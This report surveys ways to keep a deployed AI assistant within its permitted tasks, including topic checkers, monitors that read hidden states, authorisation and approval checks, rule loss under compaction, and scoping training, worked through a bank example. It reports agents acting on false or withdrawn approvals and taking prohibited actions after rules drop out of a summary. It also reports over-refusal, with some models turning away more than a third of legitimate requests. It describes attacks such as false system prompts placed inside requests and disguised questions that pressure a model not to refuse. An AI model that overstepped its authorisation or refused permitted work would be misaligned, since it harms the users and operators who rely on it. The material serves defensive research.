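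NVIDIA later used the conversations to train TopicControl, a separate checker built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It takes the system prompt and the whole conversation up to the latest message, and returns "on-topic" or "off-topic". In NVIDIA's example, the system prompt forbids talk of travel, the user asks for the most popular beach in Barcelona, and TopicControl returns "off-topic". NVIDIA's description includes no scores. The nearest evidence is the 81% for Sreedhar and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, which used the previous version of Llama. TopicControl has about 240 times as many parameters as the Singapore bi-encoder, so each check takes considerably more computation.

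### Language models that read the written policy

Policy-reading models, such as Kholkar and Ahuja's policy-as-prompt checkers, take the written policy and the conversation as input and return a verdict, often with a reason and the rule the conversation breaks. This is the most flexible method, because changing a rule means editing a document. It also usually takes the most compute to run, because the model processes the policy again with each request.

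*DynaGuard* is a family of small models trained for this job on 40,000 policies with matching conversations. The models can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict or give the verdict immediately. Hoover and colleagues found that skipping the reasoning lowered F1 by only 1.3 points. NVIDIA's successor to TopicControl, which was trained partly on the same distractor conversations, also has a fast mode and a reasoning mode. NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* recommends reasoning for complex or unfamiliar policies.

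The hardest published test, *SafePyramid* by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), contains 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The first version has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can waive or tighten another. The third rewrites everything in an invented framework with unfamiliar terms, to test whether a model can apply a policy unlike anything in its training. The rules concern safety in areas such as fraud, privacy and specialised advice, but applying them takes the same skill as applying a task policy.

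The model must name every rule the conversation breaks, usually five to seven, and no others. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it got the whole set right.

| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
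| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The scoring makes the models look worse than they would at the bank, which mainly needs to know whether a request breaks any rule. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only about half of cases. The drop from the first column to the second is more worrying, because real policies have many exceptions.

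Zhang and colleagues found that many errors on separate rules came from models matching words without checking who said them or in what sense. A model might flag an assistant for a claim that the assistant had quoted or denied. Once the policy had exceptions, a common error was to apply one because a single phrase seemed to fit, even though other parts of the conversation ruled it out. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 a great deal on the invented framework but very little on separate rules. GPT-5.5 also declined to judge 7.9% of cases when given the whole policy. The scores exclude these cases, but a bank would need a default for them, as it does when a rule produces an error.

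Judging one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. But in that version of the test, someone had already gathered the relevant exceptions for each rule. Judging rules separately also takes many more calls to the model.

Cisneros-Velarde's study, which is closer to task control, found the opposite. It uses 225 human-written requests and nine policies for a technology company's assistant, such as a ban on asking for passwords. About 53% of the requests are permitted, and many of those were written to resemble forbidden ones. A model gets credit for a forbidden request only if it names the one policy the request breaks.

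Cisneros-Velarde compared 13 methods on six open models. The simplest puts all nine policies into one prompt. Three others take the policies separately. One of these only asks about each policy, another first has the model argue for and against the request, and the third also has the model judge whether each argument is convincing. Each of these three methods also has three reworded versions. One asks whether the request is associated with the forbidden action, one asks the model to judge a step-by-step plan for carrying out the request, and one does both.

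gpt-oss-120B scored 55.1%, the best result in the study, when all nine policies were in one prompt, but only 27.6% when it was asked about each policy separately. The score probably fell because each separate question gave the model another chance to wrongly object to a permitted request. If it did so 10% of the time for each policy, and the errors were independent, 39% of permitted requests would pass all nine checks. In the study, about 41% did. The rewordings reduced these errors for most of the smaller models, but the arguments for and against helped little.

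Surprisingly, smaller models did better in both families that the study tested in two sizes. At its best, Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters beat the version with 70 billion by 3.11 points, and Google's Gemma with 1 billion beat the version with 4 billion by 20 points. Cisneros-Velarde takes this as a reason to use smaller models.

The detailed results, however, show that the small Gemma reached its 53.3% by approving nearly everything, including 94% of the forbidden requests. A program that approved every request would have scored the same. The small Llama also scored 53.3%, and it approved about 70% of the forbidden requests.

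In the study, the larger model in both the Llama and Gemma families more often blocked or allowed requests correctly, counting a decision as correct even if the model named the wrong policy. Llama scored 69% at 70 billion parameters and 57% at 8 billion. Gemma scored 61% at 4 billion and 58% at 1 billion, a gap too small to mean much with 225 requests. On the same measure, Mistral 7B scored 74% with the simplest method and gpt-oss-120B scored 72%, so a small model can do well, though its size is not the reason. Both still refused more than a third of permitted requests.

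### Monitors that read hidden states

An operator can also examine the model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes text. Researchers have used these to look for signs of false statements and of drift from the assigned task, according to *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025).

*Be responsible in your answers! Monitoring out-of-domain behaviors in domain-specific LLMs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes DomainMonitor, which checks the hidden states of a specialised assistant, such as one for programming. It detects unusual patterns that appear when somebody asks about another field, such as medicine, and suggests that the assistant refuse. The abstract reports "high rejection rates" for such requests but gives no figures for these rates or for how often the monitor stops permitted requests.

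Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, track how a language model's hidden states change from layer to layer. They first use a sparse autoencoder to break the states into simpler features, which makes it easier to see what triggered a warning. They report that this method separates out-of-domain text well in two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

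Other monitors store the hidden states of example requests and compare each new request with its nearest neighbours, as in the embedding method. An operator can change the policy by changing the examples, without any training. The extra computation is small because the model produces the hidden states anyway, but an operator that rents a model over the internet usually can't access them. It is unclear whether monitors designed to distinguish programming from medicine could distinguish an explanation from a recommendation on the same subject.

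### Choosing the threshold

Many of these methods return a probability, so the operator has to decide how high it must be before the system blocks a request. Let *p* be the probability that a request breaks the policy. Allowing the request has an expected cost of *p* × *c_miss*, where *c_miss* is the cost of a missed violation. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_refusal*, where *c_refusal* is the cost of a false refusal. Blocking is cheaper when:

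*p > c_refusal / (c_refusal + c_miss)*

Suppose the bank considers giving forbidden advice nine times as bad as turning away a legitimate question. With losses of 9 and 1, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If a request has a 0.05 probability of being forbidden, the bank allows it, because the expected loss is 0.45 for allowing it and 0.95 for blocking it. At a probability of 0.2, the expected loss is 1.8 for allowing the request and 0.8 for blocking it, so the bank blocks it even though four out of five such requests are legitimate. Someone at the bank should consider that consequence before agreeing to the loss values.

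The harm from each error also differs between rules. An unwanted poem does the bank little harm, so it might weigh both errors equally and block requests for poetry only above a threshold of 0.5. Chua and colleagues report that teams using their detector typically choose thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. By the same formula, those teams treat a missed off-topic request as between two-thirds and one and a half times as harmful as a false refusal.

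The assistant could also ask, "Would you like an explanation or a recommendation?" If trying the customer's patience counts as a loss of 0.3, and the answer settles which task the customer wants, asking has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 0.03 and 0.7. That range covers most of the doubtful cases, although a customer who knows the policy can choose the answer that gets the request allowed.

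This assumes that the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about one in ten requests with a score of 0.1 break the policy. The cross-encoder's scores were well calibrated on synthetic data in which half of the requests were off-topic. In real traffic, where violations may be much rarer, the same score can mean a lower probability. TopicControl's label has no probability, so the bank couldn't apply the formula to the label alone.

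### Requests that are hard to classify

A customer may write "How do index funds work, and should I move my savings into them?" This message asks for an explanation, which is permitted, and a recommendation, which is forbidden. If a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of one task lowers the probability of the others. When "explanation" gets the highest probability, the whole message is allowed, including the request for a recommendation. Giving each task its own yes-or-no probability avoids this, as does splitting the message before classifying it. Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark doesn't test such messages, because each forbidden request breaks exactly one policy. *SafePyramid* requires models to find several violations at once, and the low scores suggest that they often miss some or wrongly report others.

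Sometimes a message barely states the task, as when a customer attaches a form and writes "Please deal with this." The form might request a change of address or the sale of an investment, so the checker has to read it to identify the task. Chua and colleagues cut their inputs to about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and a detector with that limit would miss an instruction on page four of an attachment. Scans and photographs need a model that handles images, such as NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), which can take an image and a custom policy along with the prompt.

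A request may also belong to no category on the list. If a customer asks the bank's assistant to plan a wedding, the fixed classifier must still divide its probability among the bank's tasks, and it may choose "explaining a product" with some confidence. The bank can add an "other" category, but it can't collect examples of everything customers might ask. A detector that compares the request with the system prompt suits this case better, because a wedding is irrelevant to a bank's assistant even if nobody anticipated the request. The two methods could run together, with the detector removing irrelevant requests and the classifier sorting the rest.

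The last difficulty is that some tasks only become clear over several messages. Suppose a customer mentions being 52 with $80,000 in savings, asks what index funds have returned on average, asks the same about savings accounts, and then writes "So which would you pick?" The final message doesn't mention investing, so a checker has to read the whole conversation to recognise it as a request for personal advice.

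Reading the whole conversation doesn't guarantee that the checker will recognise the task, since Sreedhar and colleagues found that nearly all models became easier to distract as conversations grew longer. Rereading it at every turn also takes more computation. If each turn adds 100 tokens, the checker processes 21,000 tokens over 20 turns, compared with 2,000 if it reads only the new text. The bank could reduce this by running a small model on every message and calling a larger one only when the small model's result is uncertain. But the small model would need enough of the conversation to flag a message like "So which would you pick?" for the larger one.

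## Establishing who is asking, about what, and in what circumstances

A checker that recognises every task correctly still can't decide every request from its wording. Suppose somebody asks the bank's assistant, "What is the balance of account 4417?" Suppose also that bank employees can use the assistant, and that the bank has added a rule letting account holders share their balance with a relative. The task is the same each time, but the right decision depends on the context:

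| What differs | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account holder has logged in | The holder's brother has logged in |
| Consent | The brother has logged in, and the holder has agreed to share the balance with him | The brother has logged in, and the holder has agreed to nothing |
| Data owner | The customer typed the number of their own account | The customer mistyped it, and account 4417 belongs to a stranger |
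| Purpose | An employee is handling the holder's complaint about a missing payment | An employee is curious about a neighbour |
| Time | The brother's permission ends on Friday, and today is Thursday | The brother's permission ended yesterday |

### How much weight each kind of context can bear

Some of these facts are in the bank's records, such as who has logged in, what role they have and who holds the account. The bank can base permissions on them, but they can be wrong, for example if someone else is using the account holder's unlocked phone.

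Purpose is harder to verify because a login doesn't show why an employee wants to see an account. The bank could check its complaint records instead, and let employees view an account only when they are assigned an open complaint about it. Employees could still look at those accounts out of curiosity, but not at others.

Other context comes from claims in the prompt, such as "I'm a licensed adviser" or "my brother said it's fine". Since anyone can type these, a sensible rule is that a claim may make the bank stricter or change how the assistant words a permitted answer, but may not permit anything that would otherwise be refused. If a customer says they are fifteen, the bank can apply its rules for minors without checking, since few people would gain from that lie. If a customer says they are an adviser, the bank should look them up before treating them as one.

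The last kind is text from outside sources, such as emails, web pages and attached documents. Suppose the landlord's email gives a new account number and says the customer has already approved the change. The assistant can treat the number as a claim to verify, but it can't count the email as the customer's approval. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that authority should depend on where a text came from and never on its wording, so a document gains no authority by containing the words "system policy". For the same reason, operators should keep outside text away from any component that writes permissions.

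Language models don't apply these distinctions reliably. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models claims such as "the expense is approved", each true in one version of a task and false in another. The model saw the same text in both versions, so the test measured how readily it acted on a claim it couldn't check. When the claim was false and unsigned, Llama 4 Maverick requested the action 98% of the time, Nemotron 3 Super 50% and Claude Sonnet 5 never. Adding a verified identity for the sender made no difference to Llama or Claude but cut Nemotron's rate to zero. Adding details that carried no authority raised Nemotron's rate to 83%.

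In a separate test with four models, each request came with an invalid proof of approval. Nemotron and Llama attempted the action in 52% and 54% of trials, and GPT-5.4 and Claude in less than 1%. Ordinary code checked the proof before acting, so none of these attempts could succeed, which is a good reason to use this design. But a valid proof only shows who signed a claim. When Zhu and colleagues had a compromised signer endorse a false claim, the code accepted it. Requiring two signatures out of three would force an attacker to compromise two people.

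### Looking up the deciding fact

The fact that determines whether a request is authorised is often in a record that the assistant has to find. Zhao and Lin (2026) tested this in October and November 2026 with *DEPUTYBENCH*, a set of 100 office tasks such as paying invoices and changing customers' contact details. Each task has two versions, one in which the request is authorised and one in which it isn't. In 98 of the tasks, the assistant starts with exactly the same information in both versions, and the only difference is a fact in the company's records.

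The deciding facts fall into seven patterns. The examples in the last column are from the bank.

| Pattern | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target identity | 26 | Is 4417 this customer's account? |
| Consent of the person the data describes | 21 | Has the holder agreed to share the balance? |
| Scope of an authorisation | 15 | The brother may see the balance, but may he send money? |
| Precedence between rules | 15 | Has a new transfer limit replaced the old one? |
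| Delegation and identity | 13 | Is this power of attorney valid? |
| Content that may not leave the organisation | 9 | May the assistant email a fraud report to an outside address? |
| Missing evidence | 1 | Did anyone record the result of the identity check? |

A model passes a pair if it does nothing forbidden in either world and completes the work in the authorised one. A model that always refuses or always complies therefore scores zero. The server logs every tool call and whether it was authorised. Ordinary code computes the score from the log and the final state of the records, not from the assistant's account of what it did.

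The table's middle columns give the share of unauthorised worlds in which the model only read something forbidden, or went further and changed, sent or disclosed something. The last column gives the share of authorised work it completed.

| Model | Pairs passed | Forbidden reads only | Other forbidden actions | Authorised work completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% |
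| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.0% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 31.8% | 15.3% | 7.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 30.8% | 16.7% | 8.1% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.5% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 13.7% | 24.7% | 16.7% | 44.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 63.1% |
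| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 10.3% | 28.0% | 32.8% | 59.2% |

Astra and Neon are tied for the lead but have opposite weaknesses. Astra rarely did anything forbidden, but it refused or put off about a third of the legitimate work. Neon did nearly all the legitimate work, but it often opened records it wasn't allowed to see. It took no other forbidden actions.

These forbidden reads happen because looking up the fact that decides a request can break the policy. In one task, an assistant has to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and may open the recipient's confidential bank details only if the recipient has passed verification. A careful assistant reads the policy, finds that verification failed and refuses. A hastier one opens the policy and the bank details at the same time, so it has already read the confidential details by the time it sees the failed verification and refuses.

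The bank has the same problem when a customer claims to be a joint holder of his brother's account. If the assistant checks by opening the account page, it sees the balance as well as the holders' names, and the customer may not be entitled to the balance. A lookup that returns only whether the customer is a holder would avoid this.

On the 42 tasks that restrict what the assistant may read, Neon passed 10% of pairs, compared with 95% on the other 58. Across all models, 78% of violations in unauthorised worlds were reads made before checking the condition, and only 9% were wrong decisions made with enough evidence. Those shares depend on how many tasks restrict reading and on counting a read as a violation even if the assistant then refuses the request. If reads followed by a refusal didn't count, Neon's overall score would be 93%. Zhao and Lin defend the strict count because nobody can undo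 a read, and at the bank, a read would also leave the balance in the conversation, where a later answer might reveal it.

The scores are specific to this set of tasks, because Zhao and Lin used models' results to choose the tasks. At one point they replaced five of the easiest tasks with five that no model had passed, which lowered scores by one to five points. To test models on tasks not chosen this way, they wrote 24 new ones and finalized them before running any model. On the 12 without restricted reads, all four models tested passed every pair. On the other 12, pass rates ranged from 31% for Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro to 86% for Astra.

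Adding a checklist of about sixty words, which named the policy and the conditions to confirm, raised all four models to between 97% and 100% on those 12 tasks. With so few tasks, only Doubao's improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing a checklist requires knowing in advance which checks apply. The bank knows this for the task types in its policy, so it could prepare a checklist for each type and add it once the task has been recognised.

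### Checking a user's role against a database query

When permission depends on the user's role, the operator can give the model that role directly. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that translate questions into SQL queries. They defined four roles for each database in Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases and questions. The first could see everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns of each table, and the fourth very little. A question was permitted if the role could see every table and column needed to answer it.

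They compared two designs. In the first, one model read the question and the role's permissions, then either refused or wrote the query. In the second, a generator wrote the query without seeing the permissions, and a verifier checked the query against them. The table lists each result for the single model first, then for the generator and verifier. The F1 scores are for refusals, and the last column gives the accuracy of queries on permitted questions. The prompts contained no worked examples.

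| Model | Refusal F1, Spider | Refusal F1, BIRD | Correct queries, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.70 → 0.85 | 42% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.83 → 0.88 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 57% → 67% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.71 → 0.87 | 0.63 → 0.84 | 25% → 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.55 → 0.82 | 9% → 23% |

The verifier's task is probably easier because a query names its tables and columns, while a question only implies them. Klisura and colleagues describe the two-step design as consistently better, but in their results GPT-4o-mini's refusal score was lower with two steps on both collections when the prompts included worked examples. Longer policies also lowered both designs' scores. On BIRD, the two-step score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

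These are small or older models, and current ones may do better. But the verifiers in the table let through 5% to 16% of forbidden queries, and the bank doesn't need to accept that risk for database access. Once the query is written, ordinary code can compare its tables and columns with the user's permissions, as the researchers' software did to produce the correct answers for the test. A model is more useful as a verifier when the answer is prose.

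### Rules that disappear from long conversations

An assistant that establishes the context correctly may still lose it later. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software that runs long tasks periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary (*compaction*) or drops the oldest messages. If a customer writes "don't touch my savings account" in the first message, that instruction might be missing an hour later when the assistant moves money to cover a bill.

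Santos-Grueiro describes three ways software can lose a rule. It can drop the rule entirely. It can weaken the rule, so that "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" becomes "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". Or it can keep the wording but apply it to the wrong thing, for instance if "this account" now refers to a different account.

To measure the losses, Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded customer-service and coding sessions while varying how crowded the available space was:

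*pressure = length of the ordinary material / space available for it*

At a pressure of 1, the material exactly fills the space. The replay placed a rule either in a protected area or in an early message, and the table shows how often the rule survived.

| Where the rule was, and how the software saved space | Pressure 0.5 | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area | 100% | 100% | 100% |
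| Early message, AutoGen with a token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Early message, AutoGen keeping the start and end | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| Early message, OpenHands with summaries | 100% | 0% | 0% |

AutoGen and OpenHands are toolkits for building agents. Pressure in the original sessions never exceeded 0.113, so the replay shows what would happen under crowding but not how often crowding occurs.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to a forbidden action. Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe action proposals in a further test of 90 runs, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the runs, and the tool descriptions hinted at the policy in all 90. However, *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that agents took prohibited actions after compaction removed a safety rule, and *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found a similar risk in an experiment with an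 email inbox.

Ordinary performance tests may not reveal the problem. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), forcing compaction barely changed the task scores of models with very large context windows. In real coding sessions, however, summaries lost instructions like "don't touch X" far more often than descriptions of what to build. An assistant could therefore finish the job just as well while ignoring the customer's limits.

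The obvious remedy is to keep the rules outside the summary and reinsert them word for word each time the software assembles the model's input. *Governance Decay* calls this "Constraint Pinning". Santos-Grueiro adds a check, before the model runs, that all the applicable rules fit in the input. In 25 of 48 test cases with deliberately little space, reinserting the rules without this check let the model continue with an incomplete set. With the check, the system stopped in all 25.

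### Permissions and prohibitions invented in summaries

A summary can also add rules that never existed. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had small open models carry out synthetic office and coding tasks, with a separate record of what each task allowed. Partway through, the model summarised its work, and a second run of the model continued from the summary alone.

In 2,138 summaries from Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's. Invented permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher because two AI readers examined only the summaries that simple rules had flagged.

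The invented permissions were rarer but more dangerous. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary included only the approval. The model then renamed the folder in two of four attempts, but in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Across two sets of cases, the replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, and giving the model the full history cut them to zero. Chu pooled these sets after seeing the results, and the whole improvement came from gpt-oss-20b.

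It was less clear whether invented restrictions changed what the next run did. In the test Chu had planned in advance, the model asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the restriction removed, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of these restrictions had appeared after the system rejected a request for the wrong target, and removing the restriction did not give the model the right target.

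Chu traced many invented restrictions to a vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." The replacement line stated that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. On new tasks, the change cut the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the models asked for required approvals about as often as before. The new line is safe only if the operator has written down every approval requirement.

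Adding correct information to a summary may not cancel a false permission. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary, the model took the unauthorised action in 53 of 142 runs. Removing the approval reduced this to 1 run, but keeping the approval and adding the true permissions reduced it only to 42. The bank should therefore take permissions from its own records whenever the assistant acts, rather than rely on a summary.

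### Approvals that are no longer valid when the action happens

Even a genuine approval can be out of date by the time the assistant uses it. A customer might approve the landlord's $40, then cancel while the assistant is still preparing the transfer. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting a script that the user had approved running. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they can't show how common the problem is in other products.

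Santos-Grueiro also tested five models on tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. The system prompt permitted the models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
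| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The stronger models nearly always respected a notice, but most didn't check for changes on their own. GPT used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet used it in 12. A notice also has to arrive in time, and Qwen sent 12 of its 15 unauthorised changes in that condition before one could arrive.

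A test that measures only whether the assistant finished the job would miss these failures. In three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before the change. Every model except Qwen made the change in all three runs, and the benchmark's scorer gave all 12 of those runs full marks.

The proposed remedy is to check the approval again when the action takes effect. For the landlord's $40, the payment system would confirm that the approval is still in force, that the facts behind it haven't changed, and that the payee and amount match what the customer approved. It would also confirm that any earlier steps have finished and that nobody has cancelled this part of the task.

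The check and the payment have to happen as one indivisible step, or the customer could cancel between them. In tests on three small services, a separate check just before the change stopped none of the three cases with such a gap, while a combined check stopped all three.

A single approval must also meet all the conditions. Suppose the customer approves a $40 payment to the landlord's old account number, then approves $40 to a new number but cancels that second approval. The only approval still in force is for the old number. A system that checked separately for an active approval and for an approval of the new number would find both and make the payment the customer had cancelled.

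If approvals and payments are in different databases, they can't easily be handled in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action. The payment system uses up the reservation as it makes the payment. If the customer cancels after the reservation is issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. A shorter lifetime reduces that period but makes more valid payments fail. In one test across two cloud machines, about 97% of actions finished within 0.1 seconds, and nearly all within 0.3 seconds.

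The bank also has to choose which facts an approval depends on. If it tied the approval to the customer's whole record, a change of postal address would block the landlord's $40. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checks tied to any change in the service refused nine harmless actions, while checks tied only to the facts relevant to each action allowed all nine.

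## Teaching the assistant itself to stay within its tasks

An operator can also skip the separate checker and rely on the model that answers requests to refuse the forbidden ones. The bank could write the limits into the system prompt, or train the model on examples of what to answer and what to refuse. The operator then doesn't have to run a second model, and the assistant already reads the whole conversation, which helps with a message like "So which would you pick?" The disadvantage is that the same model decides whether to answer and writes the answer. If a customer persuades it not to refuse, no other component can block the forbidden answer.

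### Scoping as a function

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call this *scoping* and define it as a function. *Q* is the set of all possible requests, *D_rel* contains the relevant ones, and *D_irr* contains all the others. *R* is the set of possible answers, and ⊥ stands for a rejection:

*f : Q → R ∪ {⊥}*

*f(q) ∈ R, if q ∈ D_rel*

*f(q) = ⊥, if q ∈ D_irr*

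Yunis and colleagues also require the assistant to answer questions within its tasks as well as it did before. For example, an assistant that refuses every request for a poem fails if its explanations of retirement accounts get worse.

This function takes only the request as input. It can express the bank's rule against recommending investments, but not the rule about whose balance a customer may see, because "What is the balance of account 4417?" is the same request whoever sends it. Scoping therefore covers task type but leaves out most of the context.

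### How scoping differs from refusing harm

Safety training teaches a model to refuse a small part of all possible requests and answer the rest. Yunis and colleagues point out that scoping reverses the proportions, since a bank's assistant should refuse nearly everything a person could type. A developer can list the main kinds of harmful request but not everything that isn't banking. The assistant therefore has to refuse kinds of request that its scope training never covered, including many that its general training taught it to answer, such as requests for recipes.

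Although nearly all possible requests are out of scope, most requests customers send are probably about banking. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 are permitted. An assistant that wrongly refuses 10% of those turns away 95 legitimate requests, almost twice the 50 forbidden ones it was supposed to stop. The refusal rate for forbidden requests is therefore of little use without the refusal rate for permitted ones.

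### Prompting, fine-tuning and changes to hidden states

Yunis and colleagues took most of their data from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions. They sorted the tasks into categories, such as summarising articles or judging whether a review is positive. In each experiment, they permitted some categories, forbade others, and kept the rest out of training to see how the model handled unfamiliar requests. They normally trained on 2,048 permitted and 2,048 forbidden examples, and used three small models: Mistral 7B, Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

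The simplest method was a system prompt that listed the permitted tasks and instructed the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. All the other methods kept this prompt and added training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on correct answers to permitted requests and on the fixed refusal for forbidden ones. In preference training, it received both replies to each request and learned to favour the right one. The last method left the model unchanged and trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states to decide whether it should answer, so the probe acts as a separate checker.

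Circuit Breakers, a method from safety research, changes the hidden states themselves. If *h_old* and *h_new* are the states before and after training, the training tries to make two quantities small:

*for permitted requests: ‖h_old(q) − h_new(q)‖²*

*for forbidden requests: max(0, cos(h_old(q), h_new(q)))*

The states for permitted requests stay close to the originals, while those for forbidden requests no longer resemble them. The model then can't write a coherent answer to a forbidden request. When the researchers asked one such model for a letter to its younger self, the output included "words words TV". The bank would need software to catch this gibberish and send the customer a proper refusal.

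The table shows how often two assistants built on Mistral 7B refused requests. One could do six kinds of language task, such as summarising and writing stories. The other could do maths problems and work out the results of described functions.

| Method | Language: permitted | Language: unfamiliar, forbidden | Maths: permitted | Maths: unfamiliar, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
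| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

The trained methods all refused at least 95% of forbidden requests from categories in their training data, compared with 70% and 33% for the system prompt alone. Unfamiliar requests were much harder. The fine-tuned language assistant refused only 28% of them, fewer than with the system prompt alone. Its forbidden examples had all come from maths and programming, so it had probably learned to recognise those subjects rather than out-of-task requests in general.

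In other experiments, fine-tuning worked much better when the forbidden examples were more varied. Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning or a probe when an operator can collect such examples. Circuit Breakers did better with narrow examples, but a small change in the number of training steps could change the result greatly. Fine-tuning also raised the language assistant's score on permitted tasks from 0.25 to 0.46, because the model practised those tasks during training.

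An earlier and longer version of the paper, by Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), includes a test closer to the bank's problem. The test permitted one narrow task, such as summarising news, and forbade other kinds of summary. The trained methods generally did well when the training examples included the forbidden summaries. Without those examples, only the probe and the two methods using Circuit Breakers did well. The bank should therefore include requests for investment recommendations, not just poems and recipes, among its examples of what to refuse.

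The longer version also tested deliberate attacks. Some put a false system prompt inside the request, some began with a permitted exchange, and one used software to keep rewording the request. The system prompt and fine-tuning did badly, while Circuit Breakers did better. The researchers still conclude that "none of these methods are even close to perfect".

### OffTopicEval

An operator that rents a model may be unable to retrain it and may have to rely on the system prompt to keep it within its tasks. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones.

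They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, each with its own purpose, such as booking travel or scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt describes what the assistant may and may not do, how to handle attempts to override its rules, and what to reply when a request is out of scope. BankHelper, for example, may explain how to activate a card or where to check a balance, but may not give investment advice.

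Each assistant received three kinds of question:

- **Permitted questions.** GPT-5 wrote 50 for each assistant, and three people had to agree that each one was in scope.
- **Plain out-of-scope questions.** These were 3,351 short factual questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Every assistant received the same ones.
- **Disguised out-of-scope questions.** Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each exam question to look like part of the assistant's normal work. In one example, a request to write "8 and 2 over 4" as an improper fraction became a request to classify a customer's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit.

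The instructions for the disguises also called for reasons why the assistant must not refuse, such as a claim that refusals break the audit. The disguised questions therefore test whether a model resists pressure as well as whether it recognizes the task. Counting the Chinese and Hindi translations, each model answered more than 220,000 questions.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of two percentages:

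*score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)*

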